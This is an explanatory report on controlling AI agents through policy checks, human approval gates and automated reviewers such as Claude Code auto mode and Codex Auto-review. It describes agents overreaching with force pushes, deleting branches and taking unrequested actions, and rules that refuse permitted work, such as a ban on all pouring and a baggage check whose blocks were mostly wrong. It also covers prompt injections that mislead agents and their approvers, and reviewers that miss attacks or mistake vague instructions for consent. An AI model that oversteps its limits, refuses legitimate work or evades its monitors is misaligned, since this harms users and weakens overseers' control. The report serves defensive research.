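PolicyGuide, Kang and colleagues' system, turns the written policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for completing it. Before the agent answers a customer, a second model works out how far each request has progressed and gives the agent the first incomplete step. Ordinary code stores this progress between turns, so the procedure does not depend on the model's memory of the conversation.

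The tests used τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tasks, and counted a task as reliably solved if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The share of tasks reliably solved rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over airline, retail and telecoms tasks. It rose from 46% to 62% on airline tasks, barely changed on retail tasks, and rose most on telecoms tasks, from 19% to 61%. A system that checked only proposed account changes reached 20% on telecoms tasks.

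However, on airline tasks where the agent was supposed to refuse the customer, the simpler system was reliable in all cases and PolicyGuide in 92% of them. The workflow graph mainly helped agents complete permitted work in the right order. PolicyGuide is better seen as guidance than as enforcement, because a model judges each step and the gate is only advisory.

### Effects on the agent's own work

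Reddy and colleagues found that an agent with more rules completed more of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline's booking tools accept any properly formed request, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable ticket and report success. In 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the booking database ended up wrong and no tool returned an error.

The researchers added four short programs that read the database before each change. The first checks whether the booking may be cancelled, the second whether the baggage charge is right, and the third whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, which the airline forbids. The fourth refuses changes to any record the agent has not read. With these checks, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation.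 Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 runs, because the cancellation check uses the booking record rather than what the customer says. Agents without the checks did so in at most one of 16 runs.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 requests, all correctly. The baggage check blocked 42 requests, but only two of those blocks (5%) were correct. A company that looked only at overall success would have kept the baggage check, so each check needs its own count of correct and mistaken refusals.

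The agent also may not find a better way after a refusal. In one task, the same check kept blocking it, and it failed all five attempts.

It is unclear how far these gains carry over to other work. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. They wrote and tested the checks on a single set of tasks, and they did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions. In retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, similar checks brought no gain. Palumbo and colleagues saw the same pattern with three newer models. FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Such checks seem most useful where the underlying software accepts requests it should reject. Where a company can change that software, building the rule into it may be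 simpler.

### Missing and vague rules

These systems can enforce only the rules that someone has written. The usual safeguard is to refuse any action that no rule allows, so that a forgotten case causes an interruption instead of a loss. This is practical for the accounts agent, which needs only a few tools, but much harder for a programming agent, which may run thousands of different commands. The policy in the Tether tests allowed anything that no rule covered. Refusing by default also does not stop an action that satisfies every rule but is still wrong, such as a €3,000 payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

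Company policies are also often too vague for a program to apply. Suppose the accounts department's handbook says to query "unusual" invoices. A programmer could turn part of this into rules, such as flagging any invoice for more than twice the supplier's average, but the rules would not cover everything "unusual" means.

Rules written by a model can still be too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87% of risky programs in the part of the test that the model had not seen. Some rules protected only the system files named in the examples. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, the model banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The paper reports that the robot rules caught 95.56% of risky cases, but it also gives a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught,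 so these figures are hard to interpret.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend comparing the formal rules with the written policy they translate, to check that every requirement has at least one rule and every rule has a basis in the text. If a rule fails this check, the policy itself may be ambiguous, and someone in the company has to decide what it means.

JevAct divides the policy according to the evidence each part needs. Code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the tool records, while a model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a charge. The model's answer counts as a "no" only if it puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. With the whole system in place, all eight agents tested improved on telecoms tasks. On airline tasks, four of six agents solved more tasks reliably and two solved fewer. The method makes vague policies usable,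 but the parts that the model judges lack the certainty of a fixed rule.

### Upkeep and delay

Rules need maintenance as tools, suppliers and policies change. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a system of access rules for Linux. Their policy for Tether has 24 rules, plus lists of permitted files and websites that vary by task. They used a model to draft and revise the policy.

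The researchers proved seven general properties of the Tether policy, including that secret data never leaves the local machine, for sequences of actions of any length. A company that changes a rule could try to prove these properties again instead of relying only on test cases. The proofs cover the rules but not the software that works out what a command did. When the researchers set an adversarial agent against an early version of Tether, 40% of its attacks succeeded because of gaps in that software, but none succeeded after two rounds of repairs.

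Checking a rule rarely takes long enough to be a problem. AgentSpec's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate, and FORGE's median decision took less than one millisecond with 32 agents running at once. Tracing every operating-system request is slower, and Sistla and colleagues report that it noticeably slowed their experiments. Refusals can add more delay than the checks themselves, because the agent has to call its model again and try something else. In FORGE's email test, the average time per task rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy.

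A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for the accounts agent. But the bank-account rule can delay payment to a genuine supplier for a day, unless a second employee confirms the new account number sooner. That employee then determines how long the supplier waits and whether the confirmation is reliable.

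## Approval by a person

An approval gate can rely on a person, just as the bank-account rule relies on an employee to confirm a new account number. The protection this gives depends on what the approver sees and how many other requests are waiting.

### How a gate holds an action

Suppose the accounts agent proposes a payment of €7,200, which is above its €5,000 limit.

1. The payment software holds the request and saves the agent's state, meaning the conversation so far, the proposed call and the unfinished work. If the answer comes three hours later, the run can continue from the same point.
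2. The software shows the supervisor the payee, account number, amount and invoice, on a screen that the agent cannot write to.
3. The supervisor approves or refuses. If nobody answers before a deadline, the request expires and the software treats it as refused.
4. Before paying, the software checks that the payment about to go out is the one the supervisor approved. It also runs the ordinary rules again, because the supplier's account or the daily total may have changed during the wait.
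5. The software gives the agent the result and resumes the run.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same basic design on the major agent platforms, which pause the agent, present structured information and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also has a return-of-control mode, in which a person can change the details of an action before it runs.

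Step 4 resembles a European rule for online payments, under which the code a customer enters is tied to the amount and the payee and becomes invalid if either changes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, extend this to every argument of an agent's tool call. Their gateway stores the call, the approver's phone signs a digital fingerprint of it, and the gateway executes only the stored version. Each approval expires and can be used only once. They also audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's working cycle. In eight, they could test whether the action that ran always matched the one approved, and in four of those it could differ.

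The gateway also writes the approval screen from the stored call instead of using the agent's description. In one example, an agent asks to email a report to the user's boss with a hidden copy to an outsider, but its description leaves out the copy. Kodathala and colleagues showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the gateway's version. The researchers did not test human approvers.

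A refusal may need an explanation. A supervisor may refuse the €7,200 payment because the goods have not arrived, and the agent should then propose it again later. If the supervisor refuses because the supplier does not exist, the agent should never propose it again. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach.

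### Which actions need approval

The usual criteria are how much harm an action could do, whether the company could reverse it, and whether its effects reach outside the organisation. Applied to the accounts agent, they might give the following rules:

| Action | Possible harm | Reversible? | Reaches outsiders? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice in the books | a wrong entry | yes | no | run |
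| Pay €300 to a known supplier | €300 | only if the bank recovers it | yes | run, within daily limits |
| Pay €7,200 | €7,200 | only if the bank recovers it | yes | ask |
| Change a supplier's account number | every later payment to that supplier | yes, until the next payment | not yet | ask |
| Send the supplier file to an unknown address | loss of confidential data | no | yes | refuse |

Changing an account number moves no money, but it determines where later payments go. A rule based only on the immediate effect would allow the change without approval.

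The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied also considered whether an action fitted the task. Deleting old files is reasonable if the user asked for a clean-up but suspicious if they asked for a summary.

People may still disagree about what is risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions by programming agents. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but a company should write down its criteria instead of leaving them to whoever is on duty. Official guidance says the system's designers, not the agent, should decide what is risky.

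### The reviewers' workload

If 10% of the agent's 2,000 daily payments need approval and each takes two minutes to review, the work comes to

2,000 × 0.10 × 2 minutes = 400 minutes, or 6.7 hours a day.

Payment requests arrive at 25 an hour and take one reviewer 50 minutes to check, which leaves ten minutes of each hour to spare. After an hour's lunch break, 25 payments are waiting, and the backlog takes five hours to clear because new requests keep arriving. If requests expired after 30 minutes, the software would cancel good payments because the reviewer was at lunch.

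The work is also monotonous. If 2 of the 2,000 payments are wrong and both are sent for review, the reviewer should approve 99 of every 100 requests.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced human approval with an automated reviewer as the default in Claude Code for most of its individual and team plans. The company calls this auto mode, which the next section explains. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment comparing human approval with the automated reviewer.

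A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

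Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
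| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the human or the automated approver had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%) and let 110 through. Adding the human approver to the automated one would therefore have helped very little in this test.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even near the start, so shorter sessions alone would not solve the problem. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the beginning, and Anthropic does not say how the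 vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement promoting it. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with a company's live systems. Most importantly, the experiment does not compare how often people and the automated reviewer wrongly blocked harmless commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be chance, but it does not show which reviewer is better overall. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

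### How people use approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share were harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They evidently read some requests, although many of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different solution rather than a concern about danger.

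A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them.

Switching off the prompts can let agents damage files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of such damage and lists problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear, with some reports involving both problems.

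### Independent evidence

Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that people approve many harmful actions, though the rates vary widely. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. The players did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats.

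Players of the game also blocked harmless commands. They blocked one that set up an internal source for software packages 59% of the time, and another that cleared old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

Besides fatigue, people also approve harmful actions when the request leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor, and neither the recipient nor the file name looks wrong.

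The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
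| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People with the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though twelve requests are too few to tire anyone. Giving people more information produced most of the improvement. The benefit of rearranging that information is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Rearranging did not help when the violation depended on several linked steps, and both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of that kind.

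More information can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants checking the work of a web-browsing agent. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

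These results fit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) observed 303 people working with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed. Technical experts did worse in some tasks because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. The warnings that worked best interrupted people and were quick to verify.

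None of these experiments shows how an accounts supervisor behaves after six months in the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and that research in real workplaces is only beginning.

### Asking less often

Turan used a simulation to estimate when extra requests do more harm than good. The simulated reviewer catches everything up to a capacity *C*. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%:

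*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests already reviewed. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced this to 42%, even though the software then allowed some dangerous actions without review. Sending fewer than all actions works best in the simulation because it assumes that reviewers tire, so the result does not prove that real reviewers behave this way. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, which is much too generous, judging by Anthropic's testers.

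In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

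Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about under those rules. The comparison is weakened because no real money was at stake and Yan assigned some later recruits to the group with rules rather than at random, although the original random sample gave a similar result.

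Advance rules therefore need to decide cases, not just postpone them. Hossain and colleagues had software track where each file's contents came from and block violations of the user's instruction without asking anyone. For one of their two agents, this reduced harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 of 120 attack runs. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, compared with 104 without the block. If fixed checks could decide 160 of the accounts department's 200 daily requests, the remaining 40 would take 80 minutes.

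The software should not learn those rules only by counting approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If the software only counted approvals, a tired supervisor who approved 20 payments without reading them would teach it to make the next one without asking.

The timing of checks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. In a study with 48 people, checks during the task reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study did not measure whether the checks prevented harm, but a check at the end would come too late to stop a payment.

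### Approving plans and groups of actions

A supervisor could approve a plan such as "pay the 40 invoices that match delivered orders" instead of 40 separate payments. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage more with plans than with individual permissions. But a sensible plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the second study, which compared three displays, participants found errors least often with a flowchart of that process.

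A person who approves a plan at nine o'clock cannot take account of a forged invoice that arrives at ten. The approval should therefore list the permitted suppliers, accounts and maximum amounts, and the gate should still check each payment against that list.

Grouping requests can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in individual requests, such as the earlier run of €4,900 payments to one supplier. The results from Hossain and colleagues give some indirect support for showing combined effects, but none of these experiments tested approving requests in groups. With a single "approve all" button, a supervisor could also miss one bad payment among 39 good ones, so the screen should put unusual items first and let the supervisor remove them.

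### Second approvers and planted tests

If each approver independently refused 13.6% of dangerous actions, requiring two approvals would stop

1 − 0.864² = 25.4%.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the refusal rate with the short description was 45%, and at that rate two approvers would stop about 70%. This estimate is optimistic, because two people looking at the same misleading screen will tend to make the same mistake, and each may rely on the other to be careful. A second approver would also double the daily workload to 13.3 hours, so most companies could use one only for their largest payments.

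Who approves an action may matter more than how many people approve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes assigning reviewers by expertise, rotating them between tasks, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from the result. These proposals come without test results, but separating the requester from the approver is clearly useful in the earlier example, where a clerk tried to confirm their own change to a supplier's account.

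Planting an occasional fake bad request among the real ones is a good way to measure approvers' attention. If 4 of the 200 daily requests are tests, a company has 80 results after 20 working days, enough to estimate the refusal rate to within about 11 percentage points. It is less clear whether tests also make people more careful. The game's players did well when threats were common, but they also blocked many harmless commands, so the company should track mistaken refusals too. The software should change only the text on the approver's screen, as Anthropic's vendor did, so that no money is sent if someone approves a test.

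## Approval by a second AI model

An automated reviewer can approve or block an agent's actions in place of a person. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers. Anthropic has also published figures on the harmless actions that auto mode blocks, and OpenAI has published similar figures for its own programming agent.

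### One command in auto mode

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and copies may exist both on the programmer's computer and on a server that the whole team shares. In one incident at Anthropic, the agent responded by listing the branches on the server, selecting those that matched a pattern and issuing a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the local copies. In auto mode, the command goes through these steps:

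1. Claude Code compares the command with fixed rules set by the user or the company. A rule can allow the command, refuse it or require a person's approval. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every command that starts with `python`, because a Python program can do almost anything.
2. If no rule decides the matter, Claude Code checks for exemptions. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, run without review, since the programmer can inspect the edits later. A few sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings, are not exempt. Deleting branches on a server isn't exempt either.
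3. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and answers only whether to block. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it sees no problem, the command runs.
4. If this fast filter flags the command, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Here it should refuse, because the request was vague and the deletion may be irreversible.
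5. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent can then ask which branches the programmer meant.

Most actions never reach the fourth step, which keeps down the cost of the slower check.

If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. Any allowed action resets the count of three but not the session total, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page from September 2026. The limit of 20 therefore catches an agent whose refusals are spread out, but it can also interrupt a very long session because of mistaken refusals alone. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic reported in March, the reviewer would wrongly refuse about 20 of every 5,000 harmless actions.

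In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that the agent keeps working, although the refused action still does not run. That suits overnight jobs, but it removes a useful stopping point, because every further attempt is another chance for the reviewer to make a mistake. In auto mode, Claude Code refuses an action if the reviewer returns no verdict.

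### What the reviewer reads

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from the reviewer. It removes the explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user approved it earlier. It removes the tool results because a file or web page may contain hidden instructions that could mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. In Anthropic's tests, restoring both made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. The reviewer missed the fewest cases when it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

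However, the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. With the forged invoice, it would see a €4,800 payment to a regular supplier and an account number, but not the fraudster's email or the supplier file, so it would have little reason to refuse. A fixed rule that compares the payment's account number with the one in the supplier file is much better suited to this fraud.

Software can supply some of the missing facts. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and reports the result to the reviewer. It also checks whether a code repository is public before the agent uploads to it. A company can write its own program to attach notes to tool results, and the reviewer reads those notes.

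A separate scan checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to take over the agent. A flagged attack succeeds only if it misleads the agent despite the warning and the resulting action passes a reviewer that was never shown the attacker's text.

### The results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real cases of overreach, in which Claude had tried to go beyond the employee's request. In each case, either the employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The third contained 1,000 generated attempts to send confidential data outside, many of them disguised.

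| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoned check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check reviews only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release those actions but cannot block any others. It released about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the filter had stopped, along with 39 data leaks and five or six cases of overreach.

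Without the reasoned check, about one harmless action in twelve would be refused, and many users would probably turn auto mode off. OpenAI made a similar tradeoff in 2025 for a model that reviews code, accepting that it would find somewhat fewer faults because people bypass a check that is slow or raises many false alarms.

The 17% is the most useful of the miss rates, because it comes from mistakes Claude really made, but it is also the least certain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% if the cases were a random sample. They are not, because they include only overreach that a person or a later check noticed. The filter's 6.6% corresponds to 3.4 misses, which is not a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

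The interval for the 1,000 data leaks is much narrower, roughly 4% to 7%, but it is uncertain whether these generated leaks resemble real ones.

Anthropic calls the 17% a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent unchecked, and "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. All these figures are for a reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September the usual reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* states that in most sessions this reviewer scores each action for severity instead of writing an explanation. Its error rates may be different now.

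### Reading a vague instruction as consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code). The reviewer took this as consent to a force push, which overwrites the shared history and can destroy colleagues' work. In another, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as permission for the next.

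The error is easy to make because the instruction and the action belong to the same task. "Pay the overdue invoices" covers a payment to a known supplier but not a change to the supplier's account number, even if the payment fails without the change. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic has since defined consent more narrowly. Under its November documentation, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. Approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing permission. Restrictions apply more broadly. After "don't push", the reviewer blocks every push until the user lifts the restriction, although Claude Code may lose the restriction if it shortens a long conversation.

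By August Anthropic had introduced hard denies, which apply to actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, even if the user consents. A user who still wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer can still fail to recognise a leak, but it should no longer allow one because of something the user said.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests models on pairs of cases that involve the same operation but different authorisation. In one set of 24 pairs, three models judged both cases correctly 4, 20 and 23 times. The ability to recognise consent seems to vary widely between models, so a company that changes its reviewer model should repeat its tests.

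### Work handed to sub-agents

An agent may divide a job among sub-agents, which are other agents that it starts and instructs. This can make an action look as if the user approved it when they did not. Suppose a user asks the main agent to "clean up old branches", and it tells a sub-agent to "delete these 30 branches on the server". The sub-agent receives this instruction where a user's message would normally be, so a reviewer that looked only at the sub-agent would find a clear order and an action that matched it.

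Claude Code's reviewer checks a sub-agent's task before the sub-agent starts, while the reviewer can still see that the main agent chose the task. Each of the sub-agent's actions then goes through the same rules and review as the main agent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer examines its work and final report, because something the sub-agent read may have misled it.

If this last check finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report to the main agent, with a security warning at the top. The check cannot undo what the sub-agent has already done. The main agent may ignore the warning, but its next actions still need approval. Claude Code also reviews messages that agents send each other. The March results do not include separate error rates for any of these checks.

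### Later tests of auto mode

For the next test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic engaged for a two-week pilot, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information about the code and systems it was protecting. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

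Anthropic's main result, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, combines the shared and unseen attacks. The result on unseen attacks alone is better evidence that the improvement was general. Anthropic does not report how many harmless actions the stricter reviewer blocked, so part of the improvement may have come from blocking more often. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

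Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

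These percentages do not show which mode is safer overall, because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the monitoring flags 10 of every 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 30 of every 1,000 in auto mode. Manual approval would then have 0.63 seriously harmful flagged sessions per 1,000 and auto mode would have 0.72, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

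### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, for its programming agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands, but cannot reach the internet. Auto-review decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox, a decision the user would otherwise make. It does not check actions inside the sandbox.

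*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

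Auto-review also gives the agent a reason for each refusal and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by another route. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry. The reviewer sees that approval but can refuse again if company policy does not let users make that exception.

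Unlike auto mode's reviewer, Auto-review reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up more information without changing anything. It could therefore see that an account number came from an email, but it would also see any misleading text in that email. Anthropic found that such material made its own reviewer less accurate, but this may not hold for a different model with different instructions.

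| Test of Auto-review | Result |
|---|---:|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overreach | 90.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injection, three types of attack | 99.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injection, all types of attack | 90.2% refused |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | at least one refusal in 96.1% of runs |

The first row suggests a false-positive rate of about 0.9% among actions that need review, or 0.07% of all actions. This estimate assumes that users were right to approve the requests, which is doubtful because people approve many dangerous commands in tests.

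The prompt-injection figure of 99.3% covers attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with it. The score therefore depends partly on who decides what is serious. The MonitoringBench figure is more lenient than a per-action rate because one refusal counts as a success, even if it comes after the damage.

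OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreach and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%. These figures do not show that Codex is safer, because OpenAI tested on synthetic cases, without saying how many, while Anthropic used mistakes from real sessions. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and the company does not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

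### A direct comparison

Anthropic commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products in July 2026. The test used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm such as fraud or data theft. The figures below, reported by Anthropic, are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

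| | With automated reviewer | Without reviewer or permission checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test could show hardly any benefit from the reviewer, although Anthropic presents this as a success for auto mode. Auto-review reduced successful attacks on Codex by about 69%. Most of the gap between the products seems to come from the agents' own models.

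The comparison has other limits. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the web browser, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test covered only prompt injection, not overreach, and Anthropic reports no figures for mistaken refusals. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which should have favoured Codex.

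None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten repeats each of 72 scenarios, and repeating a scenario provides less evidence than testing a new one. If the attempts were all independent, the upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.5%. If each scenario counted only once, it would be about 5%.

### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's faults

In both products, the agent and its reviewer usually come from the same company, so they may have learned the same mistakes. For example, both might treat a database labelled "test" as safe to delete when it also holds customer records. The reviewer would then approve the agent's request to delete it.

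As with two human approvers, shared faults can greatly reduce the value of a second check. If one in 1,000 of an agent's attempted actions is harmful and the reviewer independently misses 10% of these, one attempted action in 10,000 is harmful and gets through. If half of the harmful actions come from faults the reviewer shares, so that it misses all of them and still misses 10% of the rest, the figure rises to about one in 1,800.

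The usual reply is that the reviewer has a different job from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent optimised to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so that a bad argument does not influence its decision. These measures help when the agent's own reasoning has led it to a bad action, but not when both models lack the same fact.

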